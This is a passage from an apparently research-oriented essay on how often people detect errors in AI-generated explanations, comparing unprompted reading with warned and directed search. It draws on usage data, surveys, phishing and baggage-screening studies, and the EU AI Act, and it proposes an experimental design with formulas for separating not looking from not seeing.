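The rarity of errors may also affect spontaneous noticing less than directed search. A pupil who checks a tutor's messages because of a warning has good reason to stop after several hundred sound ones. A pupil who was never checking still reads the messages to learn from them, and may notice a false statement that contradicts something she knows. If that is right, rare errors would shrink the detection gap mainly by making directed search worse. An experiment could test this by varying the error rate separately for readers who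 were asked to find errors and readers who were not.

The Berlin results suggest an easy alternative to repeating the disclaimer. In the first lesson, an AI tutor could give a false definition of the p-value, let the pupil use it, and then reveal the mistake. She would probably learn to check definitions. The experiments don't show whether she would also check the arithmetic or start to distrust sound definitions.

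## Which condition matches how people rely on AI?

Developers estimating how many flaws their users will catch can choose between very different detection rates. In the deepfake experiments by Groh and colleagues, people who had to say whether each video was fabricated caught 72% of the fakes, while people who only wrote down what came to mind expressed suspicion of 32%. The relevant rate depends on what users know about errors, what they are trying to do, and how often they check.

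### Three possible answers

One argument for using spontaneous noticing is that people open a chatbot to get something done, and those who want to save time have a reason not to check its answers. Blanchard and colleagues' review assumes that users of an organisation's AI system are typically completing a task rather than evaluating its accuracy. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) describes a survey of nine countries in which 64% of respondents chose faster and easier answers as a main reason for using AI. Only 21% said they used it because its information was more reliable than what they got elsewhere.

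On this view, warning users about errors or asking them to look for errors changes the behaviour that researchers want to measure. It also makes researchers overestimate how many errors users catch, which is more dangerous than underestimating it. An overestimate may lead a developer to release a tutor with too few safeguards, whereas an underestimate leads to unnecessary safeguards.

The argument for forewarned tests is that few people are still naive about AI. In F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), a survey of 1,500 people in the US and UK, 42.4% of chatbot users said they sometimes felt uncertain because they couldn't tell whether a response was accurate. ChatGPT displays a permanent disclaimer below its text box, and some employees have the job of checking AI output. An experiment that never mentions errors may even make people unusually trusting, because they assume the researchers have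 vetted the material. If so, a warning restores the doubt they would have outside the experiment.

A practical compromise is to treat directed search as an approximate upper limit and spontaneous noticing as the figure to expect. If people who are looking for a faulty step find it only 66% of the time, a reminder to look for errors probably won't raise detection much higher, and the developer needs another safeguard for the remaining third. The detection gap helps show which safeguard to use. If the gap is large, users could catch the flaw but aren't looking for it, so prompting might help. If the gap is small and both rates are low, users can't recognise the flaw even when they look, so they need better ways to check.

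### How often users check

Some of the disagreement is about facts, and the most direct evidence comes from real conversations. For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in January 2026. It used a Claude model to identify which of 11 behaviours that it associates with skilful use of AI appeared in each conversation. Nobody asked these users to judge anything, so they were at level 1, apart from any notice in the product. The table shows the three behaviours that involve evaluating Claude's output and one that involves directing it. The middle column covers the 12% of conversations in which Claude produced a document, code, an app or something similar.

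| Behaviour | All conversations | Claude produced a document, code or similar | Other conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked facts | 8.7% | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | 15.8% | 13% | 16.2% |
| Noticed missing context | 20.3% | 15.8% | 21% |
| Clarified the goal | 51.1% | 64% | 49.3% |

People gave Claude more direction when they wanted a document or a program, but they evaluated the result less. With this many conversations, the differences are too large to attribute to chance. Anthropic suggests that people may evaluate less because polished output looks finished, or because facts matter less in such tasks, such as designing a web page.

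Anthropic's third explanation is that people check the output somewhere else. A programmer who runs Claude's code tests it more thoroughly than one who asks Claude whether it is right, but only the second check appears in the conversation. A student's check doesn't appear either if she looks up a definition in her textbook or silently compares it with what she remembers. The 8.7% is therefore closer to a lower limit on how often people check than to an estimate of it.

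Anthropic's figure isn't a detection rate either, because Anthropic didn't count Claude's errors. Querying a correct claim would count as a check, and a conversation with nothing worth checking would count as one where the user didn't check. The sample also leaves out quick exchanges and probably has a larger share of early adopters than the general population.

Surveys can cover checks that conversations don't show, but they rely on self-reports. In F-Secure's survey, 29.9% of chatbot users said they check answers regularly, 34.6% sometimes, and 35.5% rarely or never. Yet 89.5% considered checking fully or mostly their own responsibility. Almost half (47.3%) agreed that they don't question a response further if it sounds right, which is similar to how Glenberg and colleagues thought people read a text on an unfamiliar subject.

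People's reasons for not checking suggest that reminders would solve only part of the problem. The most common reason was having no reliable source to check against (37.5%), followed by the answer looking good enough (34.4%). Only 19.2% said checking takes too long. About one in five of those who do check ask the same chatbot again, which could repeat its mistake.

F-Secure sells security products, so it benefits when users appear careless. But people may also overstate how careful they are, as Zheng and colleagues' experiment illustrated. KPMG (2025) reports less careful use at work, with 66% of people relying on AI output without evaluating its accuracy and 56% making mistakes because of AI. These are percentages of people rather than outputs, so they don't measure the share of AI answers that goes unchecked.

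Figures on how often people click source links can also mislead, because they depend on who is counted. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, only 4% of people in a Reuters Institute survey always or often click from chatbots to the original sources. Press Gazette gives 42% for what appears to be the same survey. The 4% is a share of all respondents, while the 42% is a share of those who use chatbots for news. About 10% of people do so every week, and 42% of 10% is roughly 4%, so the two figures agree.

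Of the chatbot users who click through, 44% do so to verify facts and 51% to get more detail. If people who click regularly have the same motives as the rest, about 18% of people who get news from chatbots click through regularly to verify something. This estimate relies on people's reports of their own habits, which nobody has compared with their browsing records.

It is unclear whether people check more when the stakes are higher. F-Secure concludes that they don't, but its published checking rates aren't broken down by topic, so they can't establish this. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) suggests that they do for AI answers in search engines, since many people said they verify answers on subjects like health and politics through traditional sources. If so, an experiment about earbuds could underestimate how often people would catch an error about medicine.

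Ordinary use is therefore a mixture of checking and reading without checking. If people check a share *c* of explanations, catch a share *S* of the flaws when they check and a share *U* when they don't, their overall detection rate is

*cS* + (1 − *c*)*U*.

Suppose students catch 60% of the statistics tutor's flaws when they check and 20% when they only read. If they check 9% of its explanations, close to the rate of visible fact-checking in Anthropic's data, they will catch about 24% of the flaws. If they check 30%, they will catch 32%. Both results are closer to the unprompted rate of 20% than to the 60% for people who check everything.

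The formula assumes that people are as likely to check a sound explanation as a flawed one. If they could sense which explanations were wrong and checked those, they would do better. Kim and colleagues found no sign of this, since people opened the sources about equally often for right and wrong answers.

### Do users still see warnings, and do they act on them?

Forewarned tests match real use only if users have a warning in mind when they read. Medical disclaimers, one kind of warning, have become rare in AI answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, asking each question three times. They counted the answers that included a disclaimer that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. These disclaimers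 appeared in 26.3% of answers from 2022 models, 12.4% from 2023, 7.5% from 2024 and 0.97% from 2025.

The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose use of disclaimers varied widely by topic. It included a disclaimer in 81% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about the safety of medicines, where a factual error could be dangerous. So even in 2022, someone who asked it whether two drugs could be taken together would almost never have seen a disclaimer.

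Sharma and colleagues also report that disclaimers fell from 19.6% to 1.05% for questions about medical images, but the 1.05% figure doesn't match their other results. One of the four models from 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash, included disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type. A simple average across the four models would be about 10%.

Users may still see some warnings despite the decline. Sharma and colleagues accessed the models through a programming interface, where a standing disclaimer in a chatbot's app or website would not appear, and they didn't count advice to see a doctor. A statement that a chatbot isn't a doctor is a weak form of level 3 warning, because it describes the chatbot's qualifications and the reader still has to infer that the text may be wrong.

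Companies may have commercial reasons for dropping these disclaimers. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn argues that removing them makes people worry less about false advice and use the product more. Blanchard and colleagues point out that an organisation may also warn users about its AI in a disclaimer while advertising it as reliable.

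Standing disclaimers are still common, but there is little evidence on their effect in everyday use. In *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025) surveyed people at a German university that had its own chatbot. ChatGPT's notice appeared below the prompt box throughout a chat (level 3), while the university's chatbot warned users only on its login page and was closer to level 1 after that. Among 116 people who regularly used both, self-reported caution about made-up information did not differ significantly between the two. They reported more trust in the university's chatbot and fewer made-up facts from it, although its default model also powered ChatGPT.

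This is weak evidence that the notice has no effect. The three questions about caution didn't measure one thing consistently, and the chatbots differed in other ways, including the university's logo. Everyone in the comparison also used ChatGPT, so they could have remembered its notice while using the other chatbot. Isolating the notice's effect would require giving it to some people and not others, and the trials that did so had mixed results.

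Some people read AI-generated text without choosing to use a chatbot. In the survey that Simon describes, 57% of respondents had seen or used AI-generated answers or summaries in a search engine during the previous week. Someone who searches for a train time and reads the summary at the top of the page may not think of this as using AI, so her general doubts about chatbots may never come to mind.

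People can also doubt AI in general and still trust a particular answer. Simon reports that 75% of people who used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which a message discrediting AI as a source (level 3) lowered people's general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims it had generated. The review doesn't report whether people also came to doubt AI's true claims. Most users do know that AI makes mistakes, which supports the argument for forewarned tests, but that knowledge alone doesn't put them in the same position as someone who has just read a warning about the text in front of them.

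### Invented citations in court

Lawyers should be among the users most like forewarned readers, because they have a professional duty to check what they file. Invented citations are also relatively easy to check, since a lawyer can look up whether a case exists. Yet false citations keep reaching the courts. Blanchard and colleagues cite a database by Damien Charlotin that listed 1,434 cases worldwide involving AI hallucinations as of 14 May 2026.

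According to Blanchard and colleagues, courts in the US and Canada have sanctioned lawyers for such filings, treating them as professional failures to check the work rather than excusable errors by a tool. In one Canadian child custody dispute, a lawyer who had submitted citations invented by ChatGPT had to pay costs and review all of her files.

These cases show that people with a duty to check don't always do so, but they don't provide a detection rate, because we don't know how many invented citations people caught before filing. The 1,434 failures would be half of the total if AI had put invented citations into 2,868 draft filings, but only 1% if it had put them into 143,400. The number of failures is also uncertain, because the database can't include false citations that neither the judge nor the opposing side noticed.

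Lawyers and an organisation's customers may read equally fluent AI answers, but only lawyers are professionally responsible for verifying them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

### Can a warning lower detection?

Directed search would not be an upper limit on detection if asking people to look for flaws sometimes made them catch fewer. None of the experiments described so far establishes that a general warning does this. Lewis and colleagues' warned viewers appeared to do worse than their unwarned viewers, but the two figures measured different things. Peters and Scharlau's sceptical instruction barely changed how often people rejected wrong labels.

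A narrower instruction is more likely to backfire, since a hint about p-values could make a student less careful with the rest of the text. Warnings may also turn checking into a routine. This may have happened to the Berlin engineering students who opened every reading that contradicted a wrong diagnosis and still followed the diagnosis. But everyone in that experiment was warned, so we can't tell whether the warning made them less attentive or just failed to help.

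A more serious problem is that people can discover some flaws only by using an explanation. Suppose the statistics tutor tells a student that a formula works for any sample size, when it works only for large ones. If researchers ask her to read the text for errors, she may find nothing wrong. But if she uses the formula on a practice problem with eight observations and gets a probability greater than 1, she will know something is wrong without having been warned. The detection gap for this flaw could be negative, because using the formula reveals more about the explanation than searching the text for errors does.

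The answer depends on whether the task gives feedback that exposes flaws. A program may crash if the explanation behind it was wrong, but a patient who reads a wrong explanation of a blood test may never get a result that contradicts it. Feedback may also come too late to help, as when a traveller reaches the station and finds that her train doesn't exist. A fair comparison would therefore let both groups use the explanation, ask only one group to look for flaws, and count only the flaws that people noticed in time.

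The upper limit also depends on how researchers measure it. A better display can raise the limit, as it did for Zhou and colleagues' undergraduates. Li and colleagues' learners had other work to do and could ignore the report button, so attentive people with the same knowledge could achieve a higher rate. A student who flags every explanation will have a hit rate of 100%, so a useful limit has to account for false alarms.

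With those conditions, the compromise is a reasonable rule for flaws that people can recognise by reading. Groh and colleagues' results fit it because people who judged whether videos were fake had a much higher hit rate and better discernment than those who only wrote down their thoughts. The rule is less useful for flaws that people discover through use, and developers can't predict from it how often users will switch from reading to checking.

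### Five people who rely on AI

The right level of prompting also depends on the person's job. The table compares five typical situations. A translation, a drafted reply or a piece of code may contain or come with an AI explanation, but is not itself one.

| Situation | Goal | Warning | Prevalence of flaws | Cost of checking | Who is responsible | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil with an AI tutor | Learn, finish homework | A standing disclaimer at most | Probably low | Low for a sum, high for a new concept | Mainly the school and the developer | 1 |
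| Reader of a machine translation | Understand a text | Often none | Varies with language and subject | High for someone who can't read the original | Often unclear | 1 |
| Doctor approving a draft | Answer the patient quickly and safely | An instruction to review | Varies with the system | Moderate, may require the patient's record | The doctor and employer | 2 |
| Programmer reviewing code | Keep faults out of the product | The review itself | Varies with the task | Low where good tests exist | The programmer and team | 4 |
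| Auditor of a model | Find and report failures | The assignment itself | Unknown at the start | High, but part of the budget | The auditor for the findings, the developer for the model | 4 or 5 |

The pupil is at level 1 in practice, even if the disclaimer under each message nominally puts her at level 3. She is reading to learn, and she often lacks the knowledge to spot a flaw. Errors may also be so rare that she has no reason to expect one in any given message. Experiments in which half the explanations are wrong could therefore overestimate how alert she is, and the school could use a level 4 result to estimate what she might catch in a lesson devoted to finding mistakes.

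A warning helps the reader of a translation least. Suppose a leaflet says not to take a medicine with alcohol, and the translation leaves out "not". The result is fluent and contradicts nothing else in the leaflet. A reader who knows about the medicine may notice, but others can only distrust the whole translation or ask someone who reads the original language. An unprompted test would measure how often readers notice implausible sentences, while a directed search would mainly measure how many have the knowledge or help they need to find errors that seem plausible.

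The doctor is at level 2 because approving a draft means judging it, even if the software never mentions errors. The experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which doctors edited AI-drafted replies, closely matches this situation, so it is a better guide than a test on unprompted readers. If a clinic tells its doctors to look for omissions or report every mistake, they move to level 4. If the same doctor reads an AI summary of a new treatment over lunch, she is back at level 1 because her reason for reading has changed, even though her expertise hasn't.

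The purpose of a code review is to find faults, so level 4 fits the programmer. She can also run the code, which is often easier and more reliable than reading it. But tests check only the behaviour that someone thought to test, and they don't check the AI's explanation of the code. A program can pass every test even if the explanation wrongly states that it deletes personal data after 30 days. Someone who asks a chatbot for a script and runs it without reviewing it is at level 1, even if she is a professional programmer.

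We can expect the auditor to detect flaws at the rate measured for directed search, because searching is her whole job. She moves to level 5 if the client names a failure to look for. In Adebayo and colleagues' study, people who didn't know which false cue to suspect had little success finding it with displays of what a model relied on. A test that names the cue in advance would therefore overestimate what she can find in an open-ended audit.

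### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act addresses over-reliance on AI. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include some for recruiting employees, some for grading students, and some in medical devices.

The provider must supply the system so that, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it can understand its capacities and limitations, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override or disregard that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias.

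The requirement about awareness is closest to level 3, because it concerns a general risk rather than a particular flaw. It requires enabling people to stay aware of that risk, but sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. The requirement to watch for malfunctions is closer to level 4. A provider that only displayed a notice about automation bias would have little evidence that its overseers could meet both requirements, since people can know that a system makes mistakes and still act on one. Testing overseers with planted flaws during their normal work would be much more informative.

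Article 14 does not yet apply. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment to the Act has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, as in recruitment or education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

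The article protects only some of the people in the table. It may cover diagnostic software that counts as a medical device, and a tutor that grades pupils and uses the results to steer their learning. A tutor that only explains p-values, a general translation app or a coding assistant would usually fall outside the high-risk category. Where the article applies, the duty concerns the people assigned to oversee the system, who already have a reason to check, and not everyone who reads its output.

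## How can spontaneous noticing be measured without giving it away?

A researcher can't find out whether a student noticed the tutor's false definition of the p-value simply by asking her. If he asks while she is reading, she will look again and no longer be at level 1. If he asks afterwards, she may think back over the text and recognise the flaw for the first time. Planting several flaws would provide more data, but a student who finds one will expect others. Most of the Berlin engineering students who had only heard a warning overlooked the first fault that the automated aid missed, but few overlooked the second.

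Researchers have the same problem with phishing emails. In *Phishing for the Truth*, Parsons, McCormac and colleagues (2013) had 117 people manage 50 emails in a role play, and told only half of them that the study assessed how well people identify phishing. The informed half knew what kind of flaw to expect (level 5), while the others were just managing emails (level 1). Informed participants took longer over their decisions and handled the phishing emails significantly better. They also told phishing from real emails better, so they were not just readier to call any email phishing. The experiment may understate the difference, because an uninformed person who recognised one phishing email could guess the study's purpose and watch for more.

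A later paper on the same experiment, *The design of phishing studies*, concludes that studies which directly ask people to identify phishing have limited relevance to other situations. *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* varied the order of the tasks and whether people knew the prevalence of phishing, and found the same relationships between detection ability, confidence and caution each time. The two results don't conflict, because those relationships could stay the same while the detection rate rises.

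### How an experiment makes people suspicious

The consent form may give participants their first clue. For studies that conceal their purpose, Oklahoma State University suggests telling participants that the form leaves out some information for scientific reasons. This wording doesn't mention errors, but a careful reader will realise that the researchers are hiding something.

Such vague hints may do little harm. Ortmann and Hertwig (2002), in *The Costs of Deception*, reviewed eight psychology experiments that gave participants a tip-off. Detailed tip-offs about the experiment's true purpose changed people's behaviour, while a statement that deception might occur mostly did not. Finney, who ran one of the experiments, suggested that the vague statement has no effect because participants already expect deception. If so, noticing is not fully spontaneous even in people who are told nothing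 about errors.

Ortmann and Hertwig also report that when researchers measured suspicion more carefully, typically between a third and two thirds of participants in deception studies had suspected something. In 10 of 14 conformity experiments, suspicious participants conformed less than unsuspicious ones. Accepting an AI's answer is similar to conforming, so suspicion could make participants seem better at catching flaws than they are outside the study.

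People who take part in many online studies have extra reasons to be suspicious. *What are deception studies?*, a help page from the recruitment platform Prolific, explains that researchers sometimes misstate a study's topic. Zheng and colleagues recruited only people who had completed at least 200 studies on Prolific. Such people have probably seen many attention checks, which are trick questions meant to catch careless readers. Hauser and Schwarz (2015), in *It's a Trap!*, found that people reasoned better on tricky problems if they answered an attention check first. *Prior exposure to instructional manipulation* (2016) gives a likely reason, which is that these checks teach people not to take questions at face value. If researchers need an attention check at all, they should therefore put it after the last measurement.

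Excluding people who fail the check creates another bias. *Careless Participants Are Essential for Our Phishing Study* (2021) warns that researchers may be removing the people they should study, and a student who skims her tutor's explanation is an ordinary user. Excluding people who say they were suspicious is also risky, because a student who says "I thought something was wrong with the text" may have guessed the experiment's purpose or may have noticed the flaw.

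### Ways to hide the purpose

The most basic precaution is to give people a real task whose stated purpose hides what is being measured. In *Revealing the Hidden Effects of Phishing Emails* (2023), participants played a personal assistant sorting the emails of a boss on holiday, while the researchers recorded their eye and mouse movements. Participants then classified each of the same emails as phishing or not. This second task shows who can recognise phishing when asked, although by then they have seen every email once. Another limitation is that people playing a role have nothing of their own to lose.

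*Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) made its test more realistic by sending people a phishing email ten days after asking them about their email habits, then waiting 20 days to see who clicked. However, someone who doesn't click may have recognised the attack, lost interest or never opened the email. *The Influence of Context on Response to Spear-Phishing Attacks* (Distler, 2023) instead observed 14 people in a realistic work setting and interviewed them after a simulated attack. Interviews can explain why people acted as they did, but 14 people are too few to estimate a detection rate.

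Showing each person only one flaw prevents one discovery from affecting the next, but it yields little data per person. With 100 people and one flaw each, a detection rate of 15% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Different people should also see different flaws, or the result will apply only to a single flaw. Zheng and colleagues rotated 18 breaches so that 20 people saw each one, although every participant still saw two.

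Researchers can record behavioural traces, such as reading time and eye movements, without asking any questions. But these traces can fail to show noticing that clearly took place. In Zheng and colleagues' study, participants who had first answered questions about their preferences spent about as long reading flawed responses as sound ones, yet accepted far fewer of the flawed ones. Traces can also suggest noticing that didn't happen, since a long pause may mean doubt, confusion or an interruption.

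An open request for changes lets people describe a flaw in their own words, but it misses those who notice a flaw and say nothing. In Zheng and colleagues' study, participants named only 72% of the breaches they later said they had noticed. A request for changes also invites people to judge the text, which is level 2. At level 1, the request would have to look like an ordinary feature, such as a box for messages to the tutor.

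After the task, researchers could ask students how the practice went, then whether anything in the explanation seemed wrong, and finally whether they noticed the false definition. Students shouldn't be able to change an earlier answer once they have seen the next question. The general questions give little away, but students who noticed the flaw may not mention it. More specific questions may lead some who missed it to say they noticed. To estimate how often this happens, researchers could also ask about a flaw that the text didn't contain. If 10% of students claim to have noticed that one, some of the claims about the real flaw are probably false too.

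People may also conceal what they knew. Ortmann and Hertwig describe experiments by Newberry in which an accomplice told participants about the study beforehand. Between 30% and 80% of them, depending on the condition, later denied having been told anything.

The last precaution is to reveal the flaw only after recording everything else. Participants may still tell their classmates, so it's safer to test a whole class at once. Disclosure can also affect later research. In a study by Epley and Huff, also covered in the review, people who learned that an experiment had deceived them expected to be more suspicious in future ones.

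### Correcting the false belief

Withholding a study's purpose is different from teaching someone a false definition. In *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments*, Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz describe ethics and accuracy as conflicting requirements, because protecting participants can change how they experience the test. According to Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception*, its review board may approve incomplete consent if the risk is minimal, the study isn't feasible otherwise, and participants' rights and welfare don't suffer. Participants should get more information afterwards whenever possible. A false definition of the p-value could meet these conditions if researchers correct it promptly, but a wrong dose for a medicine that participants take at home could not.

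A correction may fail even when people read it. In work by Ecker and colleagues, students kept using a withdrawn news report, though less often when the researchers gave them a replacement. In Oklahoma State University's guide, "dehoaxing" means convincing people that a study deceived them. For the p-value explanation, dehoaxing would mean pointing out the false sentence, giving the right definition and having the student use it on a new problem. To check that the correction worked, researchers could compare her answers with those of students who had read a sound explanation.

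*On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* points out that online participants who close the browser window miss both the explanation of the deception and the chance to withdraw their data. Researchers could send them the correction through the recruitment platform. If the correction came 20 days later, as in the phishing test, a student could take an exam still believing a false definition.

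### Planting test items in routine work

Airports test their baggage screeners during ordinary shifts with a technique called threat image projection. The X-ray system adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and immediately learns whether it was a projection. If she misses a projection, a message appears. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to a 1964 discussion of radar operators and industrial inspectors.

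Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Only 2.9% of the bags had a projected item, a much lower rate than that of flaws in most AI experiments. But the screeners knew they were being monitored and which kinds of item to look for, which puts the study at level 5. The technique shows how to plant rare test items in real work, but it doesn't measure spontaneous noticing.

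Test items can be recognisable as tests. In covert tests, where people tried to carry prohibited items through security, screeners found 79% of the items. They detected projected items, which are images inserted into X-ray scans, more often. In *How realistic is threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening?*, screeners rated 24% of projected images as having visible artefacts and 26% as showing unrealistic scenarios. A planted flaw in an AI explanation might similarly stand out if its style doesn't match the surrounding text.

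Hit rates alone can also mislead. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, found that some screeners never raised an alarm when no threat image was projected, while one did so for 19% of bags. These aren't all false alarms, because some bags contain real prohibited items. For checked baggage, where screeners don't see the passengers, the system can also show test bags known to be harmless. An AI tutor would likewise need test explanations known to be correct, because a student who objects to an ordinary reply may be right.

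An individual score also takes a lot of data. Buser and colleagues found that even a rough score requires about 100 projections, which means more than 3,400 bags if 2.9% of bags contain one. It's more practical to show many students one flaw each and measure the group.

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun came closer to measuring spontaneous noticing by sending simulated phishing emails to more than 14,000 employees over 15 months. The employees were doing their normal work, although a button for reporting suspicious emails constantly reminded them that some might arrive. An AI company could similarly plant a flaw in a tutoring session, with students' consent, and correct it a few minutes later. Only the first flaw would test spontaneous noticing, because the correction would warn students to expect more.

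### Comparing three conditions

The most direct test would randomly assign students to three groups that differ only in what they read about errors.

| Group | Instruction | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted use | "Use the tutor's explanation to answer the four practice questions." | 1 |
| General warning | The same, plus "The tutor's explanations may contain inaccurate information." | 3 |
| Directed search | The same as for unprompted use, plus "Look for errors and write down any you find." | 4 |

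The procedure could be as follows:

1. The researchers write several explanations, each in a sound and a flawed version of similar length and style.
2. In every group, a random half of the students get one flawed explanation and the other half get its sound version.
3. Everyone has the same practice questions, time limit, textbook and message box.
4. Students then answer the same questions about what they noticed, from general to specific.
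5. The researchers reveal the flaw, correct it and check that students have learned the right definition.

The searchers also answer the practice questions, so everyone has the same chance to discover a flaw through use. In every group, detection could mean naming the flaw in the message box or in reply to the first general question.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 15% to 25%, researchers would need about 250 students in each of the three conditions reading the flawed version and as many reading the sound version, or about 1,500 in total. None of the experiments on AI explanations in the earlier sections compared all three conditions with the same flaws.

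### Separating not looking from not seeing

The results would also allow a simple estimate of why students miss a flaw. Let *S* now stand for the share who notice it unprompted, *d* for the share who detect it under directed search, and *c* for the chance that an unprompted student scrutinises the flawed passage. If students notice the flaw only when they scrutinise it, and then succeed as often as the searchers do, *S* = *c* × *d*, so

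*c* = *S* / *d*.

With *S* = 15% and *d* = 60%, *c* is 25%.

| Of 100 students | Would detect it in a search | Would miss it in a search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrutinise the passage unprompted | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Don't scrutinise it | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

So 15 students notice the flaw, 45 could have noticed it but did not look (the detection gap), and 40 would miss it anyway.

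The warned group shows how many of the 45 scrutinise the passage when warned. If 30% of warned students detect the flaw, the warning has raised the share who scrutinise the passage from 25% to 50%. Another 30 in every 100 could have noticed the flaw but still did not look.

The estimate of *c* depends on several assumptions. The table shows how it changes when each one fails.

| What happens instead | New estimate of *c* |
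|---|---|
| 5% of students who don't scrutinise the passage notice the flaw anyway | 18% |
| Unprompted students scrutinise less carefully and catch 40% | 38% |
| Mostly knowledgeable students scrutinise it, and they catch 90% | 17% |
| Unprompted students report only 72% of what they notice | 35% |
| Only 80% of the searchers really search | 20% |

The first failure is likely with obvious errors, since people check some statements involuntarily. The second and third have opposite effects, and both could occur at once. The 72% comes from Zheng and colleagues' study and may differ elsewhere. If some searchers don't actually look for flaws, *d* no longer measures what students are able to see. In the last row, 75 of 100 students could detect the flaw, so only 25 would miss it even if they looked.

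The split into 15, 45 and 40 students depends on a weaker assumption than *c* does. If the two detection rates are accurate, the split holds as long as everyone who notices the flaw unprompted would also find it in a search. But the 45 may then include some students who looked unprompted and missed the flaw because they didn't look carefully enough. Even this weaker assumption can fail if a search distracts students from a problem they would otherwise discover by using the explanation. In that case, between 45 and 60 students would detect the flaw only in a search, and between 25 and 40 would miss it either way.

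False alarms can change the result much more. Suppose 10% of unprompted students and 20% of searchers object to the corresponding sentence in the sound version. Some objections to the flawed sentence then probably come from students who haven't seen what is wrong with it. If *H* is the hit rate and *F* the false alarm rate, the share who really detect the flaw is about

(*H* − *F*) / (1 − *F*).

This correction lowers *S* from 15% to about 6% and *d* from 60% to 50%, so *c* falls from 25% to 11%. It assumes that students who don't see the flaw object to the flawed sentence as often as other students object to the sound one. Counting only objections that explain what is wrong makes the correction smaller.

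The deepfake experiments by Groh and colleagues allow a rough trial of the method, though they used videos instead of explanations. After correction for false alarms, about 28% of people noticed a fake when asked only what came to mind, and 67% detected one when asked whether the video was fabricated. That gives a *c* of about 41%. This estimate could be too low, because some people may have suspected a fake but written about something else.

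Small groups also make the estimate of *c* imprecise. With 250 students per group and no false alarms, the 95% confidence interval for a *c* of 25% runs from about 18% to 34%. With 50 per group, it runs from about 12% to 50%, which is too wide to tell whether most of the students who could have noticed the flaw had looked.

### What a study must report

It isn't enough for researchers to write that they did not mention errors, since people may still have had to judge accuracy or check a list of requirements. Readers need the exact wording of the recruitment notice, consent form and instructions, and the order of all questions and attention checks. A study should also report:

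- how many flaws each person encountered, among how many items, and the detection rate for the first flaw alone;
- what counted as detection, and how often people objected to matching sound text;
- the main task, the time limit, and what people could use to check the explanation;
- what people knew about the subject, and how much experience they had with studies that involve deception;
- how many people the researchers excluded for carelessness or suspicion, and the detection rate with those people included;
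- when participants learned about the flaw, how many left before then, and whether the correction worked.
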